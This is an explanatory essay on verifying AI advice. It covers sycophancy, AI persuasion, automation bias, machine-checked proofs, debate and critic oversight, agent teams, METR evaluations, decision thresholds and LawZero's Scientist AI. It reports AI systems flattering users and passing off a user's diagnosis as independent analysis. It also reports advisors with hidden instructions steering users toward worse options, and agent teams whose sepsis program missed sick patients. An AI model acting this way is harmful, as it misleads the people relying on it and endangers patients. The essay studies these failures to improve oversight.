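An advisor can also mislead people by agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues gave about 1,600 people AI answers about personal conflicts. Those whose answers took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated those answers as better and trusted the AI more.

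Experts seem to favour familiar ideas too. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), scientists rated AI-generated ideas as more feasible and more likely to be true if the ideas resembled their own work. This may partly be good judgement, since scientists tend to work on feasible ideas.

Agreement is harder to recognise when the advisor doesn't openly endorse the user's view. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes how a model can adopt a diagnosis a clinician suggested and later present it as if it came from independent analysis. The clinician may then mistake the answer for a second opinion.

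The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo fears the same problem at the top of government, arguing in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026) that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them "with the authority of objective analysis".

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a president is 70% sure that a rival is bluffing, and asks an advisor that judges such questions correctly 80% of the time. If the advisor analyses the question independently and agrees, the president should be about 90% sure:

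0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.90

If the advisor always repeats the president's view, its agreement gives no evidence that the view is right, and the president should still be only 70% sure. If it repeats the president's view half the time and analyses the question the other half, the president should be about 78% sure. The president couldn't tell from a single answer which kind of advisor gave it.

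No experiment has tested presidents, and AI advice could have the opposite effect on them. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggests that AI systems, when used effectively, can challenge leaders' assumptions. A leader who wants an independent answer could first ask the question without revealing a preference.

### Wrong answers that are well argued

In text conversations, AI can now persuade people more effectively than some of the best human debaters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them beforehand. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported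 it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and began within a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

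Hackenburg and colleagues' results imply that a convincing case is poor evidence that an answer is right, since the AI could make one for whichever position it had to defend. The results don't show how often people accept false statements, because the researchers told the AI to persuade, and policy proposals aren't true or false. An official who doubts a well-argued wrong answer may still lose the argument in front of colleagues, because the AI can produce supporting claims faster than anyone can check them. Shorter answers would reduce this advantage, but even the restricted AI was as persuasive as the best human group.

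People may also fail to notice that an advisor has given them bad advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which some AI advisors had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. The 233 participants faced everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. These advisors raised the odds of preferring a worse option five- to eightfold, but at least three quarters of participants still called them helpful. The bad advice was deliberate, but users who can't detect sabotage from the advice itself may find an honest error just as hard to detect.

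### Rejecting good advice

Distrust of correct advice can also kill people. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

Physicians also fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have access to it.

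The dermatology study shows the same pattern. Physicians who were wrong failed to adopt CORA's right answer 61 times, while physicians who were right switched to its wrong answer 17 times. If they had always accepted CORA's answer, they would have been right 87.5% of the time instead of 82.6%. A general warning to distrust AI could therefore do more harm than good on questions like these. This may not hold for an irreversible decision, where accepting one wrong answer could do more harm than rejecting many right ones.

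It is unclear how often people underuse AI advice in military decisions. Kahn and colleagues report that both cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. But they counted advice as rejected whenever a person kept their first answer, and judging by their trial numbers, this seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice.

Overreliance may be less common at work than in experiments. In a trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found that the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help were barely distinguishable from the notes of those who didn't. The doctors evidently weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but the notes would look just as similar if they had ignored it.

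### What helps people catch errors

Explanations have a mixed record as a safeguard against wrong AI advice. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that physicians are often sceptical because they can't see the evidence behind a model's diagnosis. Giving them a rationale may increase their trust without helping them spot mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations can occasionally increase trust in wrong advice.

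Some people respond to being told how far to trust an advisor. In the aircraft test, participants were told either that their advisor had been extensively tested or that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials with the advisor described as well tested and 4.6% with the one still being tested, whereas the public changed theirs almost equally often with both. The description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so this shows only that cadets paid attention to it. A stated confidence of 95% would help such people only if it were accurate, which it often isn't on hard questions.

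Deciding first gives people a view of their own to compare with the advice, but it doesn't reliably protect them from bad advice. The dermatologists had all written down an answer before they saw CORA's, and they still gave up about a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong. There is better evidence for a broader set of measures, which Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested in a 2021 experiment with 199 people. Participants had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. Taken together, these measures reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

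Extra time probably helps only if people use it to check the AI's work. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) studied 20 professionals who took the same data-science test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and examined the agent's work, so they finished less. An institution that rewards people for finishing quickly would discourage this kind of checking.

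Training and experience seem to help most when people can check the advice against something they can see, as radiologists can by looking at the scan again. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did, and in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of 20 radiology residents, those with more training showed much less automation bias. But among the analysts in Anthropic's trial, who had no right answer to check against, neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence.

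Experiments also give some evidence that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more overreliance errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

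## Tests of methods for checking AI answers

Radiologists who doubt an AI system's advice can check it against the scan, but most people who take AI advice have no such easy check. The table ranks six kinds of advice from easiest to hardest to verify.

| Advice | Best available check | Delay | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program checks every step | Minutes to hours | Whether the theorem answers the question that people asked |
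| Tested code | Running it on cases with known results | Seconds to hours | Untested inputs, and tests that don't match what the user wanted |
| Laboratory result | Another laboratory repeats it, preferably with a different technique | Weeks to years | Errors that both techniques share, and conditions outside the laboratory |
| Short-range forecast | Waiting, then scoring many forecasts | Days to months | Rare events, and forecasts that changed the outcome |
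| One-off strategy | Independent analysts argue about it beforehand | Years, if ever | How the rejected options would have turned out |
| Safety assessment | Tests before release, and outside review | Possibly until after release | Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use |

The order is rough, since some measurements take a minute to repeat and some programs have millions of lines. The biggest change comes after the fourth row, because an institution that is willing to wait can usually get the evidence for the first four kinds before it commits. For the last two, the decisive evidence tends to arrive after the decision, and earlier checks depend largely on somebody's judgement. Advice often mixes the kinds, as in the invented grid report, which combined arithmetic, simulator tests and a conclusion about safety.

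### How a proof checker works

The strongest check in the table is machine-checked proof. Lean, a widely used proof checker, combines a language for writing mathematics with a program that checks what people or AI systems write in it. The process has five steps:

1. Somebody writes the claim in Lean's language. "The sum of two even numbers is even" becomes: if a = 2m and b = 2n, there is a whole number k such that a + b = 2k.
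2. A person or an AI system writes a proof, often using shorthand commands that search for routine steps.
3. Lean expands the shorthand into a complete proof. In the example, the proof gives k = m + n and derives 2m + 2n = 2(m + n) from the rules of arithmetic.
4. A small program called the kernel goes through the complete proof and rejects it if any step breaks the rules of logic.
5. Lean can list the axioms behind the proof, meaning the assumptions it takes for granted. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard ones, so an unfinished step or an extra assumption stands out in the list.

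The kernel applies the same rules to every proof, so fluent or impressive writing doesn't make a proof more likely to pass. When Demski asked older models for proofs, the proofs often included a step that assumed the conclusion. In Lean, such a step would either fail or show up as an extra axiom. The model's overconfidence also did little harm in the study of 87 open problems, because a proof counted only if a computer verified it. The kernel could contain a bug, but people can recheck the proof with a second kernel written by someone else.

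### Two theorems from November 2026

The ordinary way to multiply two n-by-n matrices, which are square tables of numbers, takes about n³ multiplications, so doubling n multiplies the work by 8. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method in which doubling n multiplies the work by only 7, which lowers the exponent from 3 to log₂7, or about 2.81. Later methods lowered it to about 2.371, and many researchers expected the lowest possible value to be 2.

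On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, so each doubling of n multiplies the work by about 4.76. In October, the company had published a method that reaches this exponent, and the new proof shows that no method can do better. On the same day as the proof, it released a second result about the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method takes about N log N operations for N samples. The second proof shows that at least about N√(log N) operations are necessary, and that this number times an arbitrarily small power of log N is enough.

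Expert opinion would have been a poor check on the first result. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), recalls that some of his colleagues were extremely confident that the exponent was 2. Aaronson doubted this, but he had never expected proving any limit above 2 to be much easier than settling whether P equals NP, the most famous open question in computer science. A panel of experts asked whether "9/4" was plausible might well have rejected it.

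Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that OpenAI published the formal statement of its matrix multiplication theorem in a short, readable file. A tool called Comparator can then confirm that the Lean proof establishes exactly that statement and uses only the three standard axioms. A reader who trusts Lean and Comparator has to judge only that file, instead of judging the 111-page paper or relying on opinions about whether the proof is correct.

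Outsiders have since repeated the checks. On December 5, *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reported rebuilding all 592 modules of the matrix proof and passing them through two checkers written in different programming languages. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reported that a blogger called Ikesan had already rebuilt the Fourier proof in about four hours. Ikesan also changed the exponent in the statement to a wrong value, and the check rejected it. Submitting a false statement is a useful test of any reviewer, human or machine, because a reviewer that approves everything will also approve a correct proof.

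Without a formal proof, checking is much slower. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 188 papers that OpenAI had released by October 7 in theoretical computer science, combinatorics and related fields. Some have Lean proofs, but the company warned that some of the others could have issues. In October, OpenAI withdrew three unformalised papers in algebraic geometry after someone found a sign error. Another October paper gave a method for multiplying whole numbers that was faster than almost anyone had thought possible. David Harvey, who had helped to find the previous best method, studied it with another AI model's help. Two weeks after the release, he still had not checked most of the details and could say only that the result was plausible (Harvey, 2026, *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*).

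People can also check a result by deriving it themselves. Within weeks of OpenAI's October method for multiplying matrices, several mathematicians had re-proved it. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026), written in the same period, explains the method and gives an explicit algorithm. Such work gives people an understanding that a check in Lean does not, but few mathematicians have the skill and time to do it for 188 papers.

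### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker can't determine whether a theorem answers the question somebody had in mind. For example, the Lean statement of the matrix theorem leaves out division, which the paper allows. Strassen showed in 1973 that leaving out division does not change the exponent over infinite number systems, so the difference is small, but recognizing this took a person who knew the field. The paper also proves that multiplying two n-by-n matrices always takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, a more specific limit that the Lean proof doesn't cover. The statements of the Fourier result match, although the Lean proof leaves out a corollary about multiplying polynomials.

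The larger gap is between the theorem and practice. Suppose a hospital engineer reads that the standard Fourier method is not the best possible and asks whether to replace it in MRI scanners. The theorem counts only arithmetic operations and ignores everything else, including moving data in and out of memory. For a million samples, log N is roughly 20 and its square root is roughly 4.5, so Maier estimates that even a perfect implementation would reduce the work by a factor of four or five at most, before allowing for unknown constants that could cancel the gain. An advisor that recommended the replacement because of the theorem would be giving bad advice, even though the theorem is correct.

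A theorem that guarantees safety for every system meeting certain conditions is trivially true if no system can meet them all, and this may not be obvious from the conditions themselves. Mathematicians guard against this by constructing an example that meets the conditions, and *Go Check Yourself* includes one for a lower bound used in the matrix proof.

The same gap would appear if the laboratory in the grid case had asked for a proof. An AI system might prove that the controller never overloads a line in a mathematical model of the grid. If the model left out how the controllers react to one another, Lean would accept the proof and the blackout would happen anyway. The proof would still be useful because it would rule out many other mistakes and require somebody to list the assumptions. Engineers could then examine that list, but they would have to notice what was missing from it.

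Software tests have a similar weakness, because a program can pass every test and still not do what its user wanted. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied AI debates about code and found that some tests in a standard set of programming problems didn't match the written instructions. They noticed the mismatches by reading the models' arguments about the answers, so in this case AI review helped to check the tests themselves.

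### Reviewers and debaters

When no program can settle a question, another AI system can review the answer or argue against it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides who is right. In early experiments, debate usually helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but it did little when the judge could see everything.

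Elasky and colleagues tested a simpler arrangement on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. One model proposed an answer and defended it. In the debates, a second copy of that model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The table compares the judge's scores with and without the critic. The score gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones.

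| Debater and judge | Task | Problems the judge solved alone | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

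With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points. In the three pairings where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge worked through its objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking when it had a critic to quote. For example, among the correct verdicts reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 67–82% of those reached without a critic but only 16–31% of those reached with one.

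A single objection from the critic worked as well as a full debate, and the two led to the same verdict 94–99% of the time. On the programming problems, adding a second advocate did not work as well as adding a critic.

When critics helped, they reduced the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the earlier example, reviewers passed 30% of unsound proposals, and three quarters of the proposals they accepted were unsound. If a critic reduced the 30% to 20%, two thirds of the accepted proposals would still be unsound. Five pairings are also too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues did not test questions without clear answers.

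People seem to benefit from debate too, though not enough to make it a reliable check. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Before the debate, 41.3% chose correctly, worse than guessing, partly because the design included many people with mistaken beliefs about the subject. Afterwards, 57.6% chose correctly. When a single AI argued for one of the statements, which was false half the time, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

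People who had read a debate were therefore still wrong 42% of the time when choosing between two options. Groups did somewhat better and were right 65.3% of the time when they used weighted voting. But in discussion groups with similar members, a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the wrong one. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had found a smaller benefit from debate on claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, while a single AI adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

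AI judges gave less consistent results. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Before reading anything, both models were already far more accurate than people, so they had less to gain. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges imitating particular people reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. An institution choosing a judge should therefore find out how accurate each candidate is without help, as well as how much it improves.

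### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Adding more AI reviewers can make an answer less safe if each one assumes someone else is responsible for the result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one acting as manager and eight as programmers. Both had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

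The instructions asked for two things that were impossible to achieve together. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice, and teams sacrificed patients' welfare much more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 and 5 points for two less capable models.

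Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The programmers concentrated on their own parts. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to fix the problem if they did notice. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap.

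Code review did not reliably make the teams' programs safer, whether it was done by the other programmers, separate reviewers or the manager, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole program. A group chat helped some models. The best single change was to name one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any part of it. This worked well for three of the five models. Adding a written statement of safety requirements from the manager reliably brought the teams back to a single agent's level of safety. The statement didn't lead to more testing, so it probably helped by making each programmer more cautious.

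The critic in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues may have done better than these reviewers because it judged one complete answer. The safety lead could also repair what it found. But the evidence from the teams covers only five models, all Anthropic's, and is strongest for the sepsis task. On a second task, recommending news articles, the gaps ranged from 3 points, for Mythos Preview, to 17, and diffusion of responsibility explained them less clearly.

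The grid report could have gone wrong in the same way. If ten agents had each checked one set of results, every check might have been sound, but no agent would have been assigned to check whether the ten sets came from the same simulator.

### Measuring work that is hard to score

METR, which tests what AI systems can do, ran into a similar difficulty with its own measurements. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

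Such tasks are becoming harder to supply. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) noted in January that few of its tasks were beyond the latest models. New tasks have to be longer, and someone has to time people doing them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks, at 32 hours per task, would take 3,200 hours of work and easily cost more than a million dollars.

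The human timings also limit how exact the results can be. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the rate of improvement barely depended on the timings, but the horizons did. If the timings were all off by as much as people typically differ from one another, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

Tasks that call for judgement raise a different problem, because their scores are opinions. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks from METR's November report. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both results suggest that AI is still weak at some of the work behind a safety assessment. If the staff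 approved a later model's designs, however, they would have no answer key for checking whether the designs had become better or only more convincing.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent acceleration in AI progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, so developers can train models on them. It warns that other work may not have sped up as much. If that continues, a model's published scores will come mostly from the top rows of the table, while governments and companies may want its advice on work in the bottom rows.

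Evaluators can struggle to reach a firm conclusion even with extensive access to a company. METR's researchers had such access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published version omits most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic removed it to keep it from competitors, so outsiders can't retrace how METR reached its conclusions.

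### Is checking easier than producing?

Optimists about supervising AI often argue that checking an answer is easier than producing one. This is clearly true when checking means multiplying two factors or running a proof through Lean. It was also true, to a lesser degree, in experiments by Elasky and colleagues, where models that solved 60–74% of problems correctly judged whether answers were right 76–91% of the time. The difference is smaller than it looks, because a checker that approved every answer would have scored about as well as the solver.

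Answers are often easy to check because whoever produced them did extra work to make them so. The matrix proof takes only hours to check because a person or a model wrote it out in 592 modules of code. Harvey, who had only an ordinary paper to work from, was still unsure after two weeks. The advisor can therefore sometimes take on the burden of proof from the reader, which is worthwhile when the advisor is a machine that works quickly.

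*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies this idea to conversations with a model. A person accepts a claim only if it passes a series of small checks, each with a known limit on its chance of passing a false claim. If the limit is one half, a false claim has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten checks. The limit has to hold whatever happened earlier in the conversation, since the model's answers can influence which question comes next. This rules out the kind of shared flaw that made ten safety studies much weaker than they seemed. Nobody knows how to set the limit for a fuzzy question.

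Checking an answer can be harder than producing it when the answer claims that something doesn't exist. One failed test shows that a program has a fault, but tests can show that it has none only by covering every possible input. A program that takes a single 64-bit number as input has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all. A proof can sometimes cover every case at once, provided somebody can state exactly what counts as a fault.

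"This strategy will not provoke a war" and "this AI system is safe" are also claims that something doesn't exist, and nobody can list all the cases or define the fault exactly. A model may take an hour to write a convincing report that a system is safe. To confirm it, a reviewer would have to look for dangers the report doesn't mention, which is often the hardest part of producing a good assessment.

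## Rules for acting on advice that cannot be checked

People often have to decide whether to follow advice before anyone can check that it is right. How reliable the advice must be depends on what they could gain or lose by following it.

### How small the chance of error must be

Let p be the chance that the advice is wrong. Compared with not acting, following it brings a gain G if it is right and a loss L if it is wrong. The average result of acting is (1 − p)G − pL, which is positive only if

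p < G / (G + L)

The same arithmetic applies when a model decides whether to answer a test question that carries a penalty for mistakes. If the loss from an error would be 1,000 times the gain from being right, the chance of error must be below 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%, to justify the risk.

An advisor could show that it is this reliable through its track record, but the record would have to be very long. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that 3,000 independent answers are all right is

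0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

An institution therefore needs about 3,000 answers without an error before it can say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is no higher than 0.1%. One error raises the requirement to about 4,700 answers. The table shows the upper limits on the error rate for shorter records without errors.

| Answers checked, all of them right | Highest error rate still plausible | Largest loss worth risking, as a multiple of the gain |
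|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 3 |
| 100 | 3% | 33 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 330 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

One-off decisions never supply such a record. A government that faced one comparable decision a month would need 250 years to build one, and it would have to find out each time whether the advice had been right. Developers would also have replaced the model many times by then. A record on thousands of easier questions can't take its place, because a model that is reliable and well calibrated on one type of question may not be on another. The confidence has to come from something else, such as an argument that people can follow and test.

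The rule sometimes favours acting on advice that can't be checked. If an advisor recommends evacuating a city before a hurricane, ignoring a correct warning might do 100 times as much harm as evacuating for a false alarm. In that case the city should evacuate unless the advice is more than 99% likely to be wrong. A general ban on acting on unchecked advice would therefore cause some disasters.

An institution can make a risky decision acceptable by reducing either the chance that the advice is wrong (p) or the loss if it is (L). Suppose the loss would be 1,000 times the gain and the advice has a 1% chance of being wrong. Checks would have to catch about nine errors in ten before acting made sense. If the institution could instead reduce the loss to 10 times the gain, any chance of error below 9% would be acceptable, including the original 1%. When advice is hard to check, limiting the damage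 is often more practical.

### Safeguards and their record

A small first step limits the loss only if people wait to see its result before taking the next one. In March 2006, doctors in London gave six healthy men a new antibody called TGN1412, at a dose 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in monkeys. They started the infusions about ten minutes apart, which was too soon to see how one man reacted before dosing the next. All six became critically ill, though they survived. European regulators later advised leaving time between dosing the first volunteers in such trials.

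Some dangers also appear only at full scale. In the invented grid case, a trial in one country might have gone well because the controllers did harm only when many of them reacted to one another.

Independent sources reduce the chance that an error goes unnoticed. On November 9, 1979, computers at the US air defence command displayed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training scenario had entered the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of missiles, and dismissed the alarm within minutes. The check worked because the training data had affected the displays but not the sensors.

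Independence is hard to achieve, however. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students at two universities wrote separately from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than unrelated errors would explain. AI models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so agreement between two of them is probably weaker evidence than agreement between a satellite and a radar. Institutions also sometimes ignore a second source they already have. Boeing's 737 MAX had two sensors measuring the angle at which the wings met the air, but the software that could push the nose down used only one at a time. False readings set off that software in two crashes that killed 346 people.

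Labels can show which claims in a report came from AI. After misjudging Iraq's weapons programs, US intelligence agencies adopted standards requiring analysts to describe the quality of their sources and to separate evidence from assumptions. An AI label would apply the same idea, but it has to stay attached when the claim is copied, for example into a standard report like the one about the Chinese ship. Software should probably attach the labels, since few of the analysts in Anthropic's experiment mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. A label mainly helps a reviewer see where to look, and there is little evidence that it improves decisions by itself.

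A review is more likely to happen if one named person is responsible for it. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist uses a similar principle by having team members confirm specific facts aloud before and after an operation. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world, deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after the hospitals introduced the checklist. But when 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted it, deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could easily be chance. Nearly all of the Ontario hospitals reported high compliance, but some staff may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks.

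The US Air Force had a similar failure in August 2007, when a bomber carried six nuclear missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana by mistake. The rules required several people to verify the warheads. One officer inspected only the missiles under one wing, all of which had dummy warheads, and nobody noticed the real ones for about 36 hours. A rule that requires verification should therefore require checkers to record what they examined, as well as sign.

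People also need a right to delay. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that a real attack would involve so few, and he reported the warning as a false alarm before he could confirm that it was one. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. Institutions cannot count on people to use their own judgement under such great pressure, as Petrov did.

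Airline pilots have a clearer right to delay. They can abandon a landing and try again, and airlines generally require them to do so when an approach is unstable. The Flight Safety Foundation found that crews abandoned only about 3% of unstable approaches. For large one-off actions, a compulsory pause may therefore work better than a right to delay that people are reluctant to use.

People can score advice later if they keep records of it. One Canadian intelligence unit attached numerical probabilities to its forecasts, and in 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes compared 1,514 of them with what had happened. The analysts were very accurate and somewhat underconfident, especially on harder and more important questions. Mandel and Barnes could not have found this if the forecasts had said only that something "might" happen. A record of AI advice would need to include the question, the model version,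 the answer, its stated confidence and what people did with it.

### What official rules require

Governments have rules for verifying AI output, but these rules cover strategic advice poorly. An April 2025 White House memorandum requires US agencies to test and monitor high-impact AI and to provide human oversight. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, so the memorandum can apply to advice, but it exempts national security systems.

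The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't cover a chatbot that helps write an intelligence report, because the chatbot isn't a weapon. A separate White House framework from October 2024 addressed this use more directly by prohibiting agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless they warned the reader. But it probably would not have covered the report on the Chinese ship, because the analyst had also supplied intelligence from other sources.

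The European Union's AI Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. At least two competent people must normally verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it. The Act exempts military uses, but the rule is a useful model because it specifies who must check what, and when.

### How Scientist AI is supposed to work

These safeguards leave the advisor itself unchanged. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a different kind of advisor at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as limiting a system's goals and its means of acting while letting its intelligence grow.

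The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference engine uses those theories to work out how likely an answer is. This means the answer doesn't have to depend on one theory. Suppose the system gives a 90% chance to a theory under which the grid has a yearly collapse risk of 0.001%, and a 10% chance to one under which the controllers interfere with one another and the risk is 5%. The combined risk is

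0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.005

The system would report a risk of 0.5% a year, about 500 times the figure that reassured the operators in the invented case.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide the work slightly differently in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. An Explainer proposes statements that might bear on a question, and a Predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true and averages over them to reach an answer.

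The training data would also separate facts from claims. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* treats direct measurements, proven mathematics and the results of running code as facts. Everything else is recorded as something somebody said, and the Predictor has to estimate whether it is true. Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers, including whether people like them. If this works as planned, it would remove the pressure that leads current models to flatter users and oversell their work.

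The system states its uncertainty as a probability, such as a 5% chance of rain in Montreal on a given day. Before releasing an answer, it estimates how much the release would raise the risk of a harm that its designers have specified. If the increase is too large, it withholds the answer and returns "noprediction". In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but the system returns "noprediction" because releasing that figure would be too dangerous.

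By late 2026 Scientist AI was still a design. Bengio and colleagues set requirements for sorting facts from claims but don't provide a finished method. In November, LawZero's research page listed theoretical papers and experiments on existing language models, but no working Scientist AI. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027, initially as a guardrail that blocks risky actions by other AI systems. Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in April that a model on the scale of the leading ones would cost billions. Critics doubt that it can arrive in time.

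### If its picture of the world is wrong

Scientist AI could still make the mistake in the invented grid case. If the Explainer never proposed that the controllers might interfere with one another, the Predictor could not include that possibility in its average, and the reported risk could stay at 0.001%. More computing power would bring the system closer to the best conclusion its data and starting assumptions support, but it would not supply missing measurements. A commenter on the 2025 proposal pointed out that several world models can fit the same data and give different answers. The system should report that uncertainty, but it can do so only if it has considered the alternative models.

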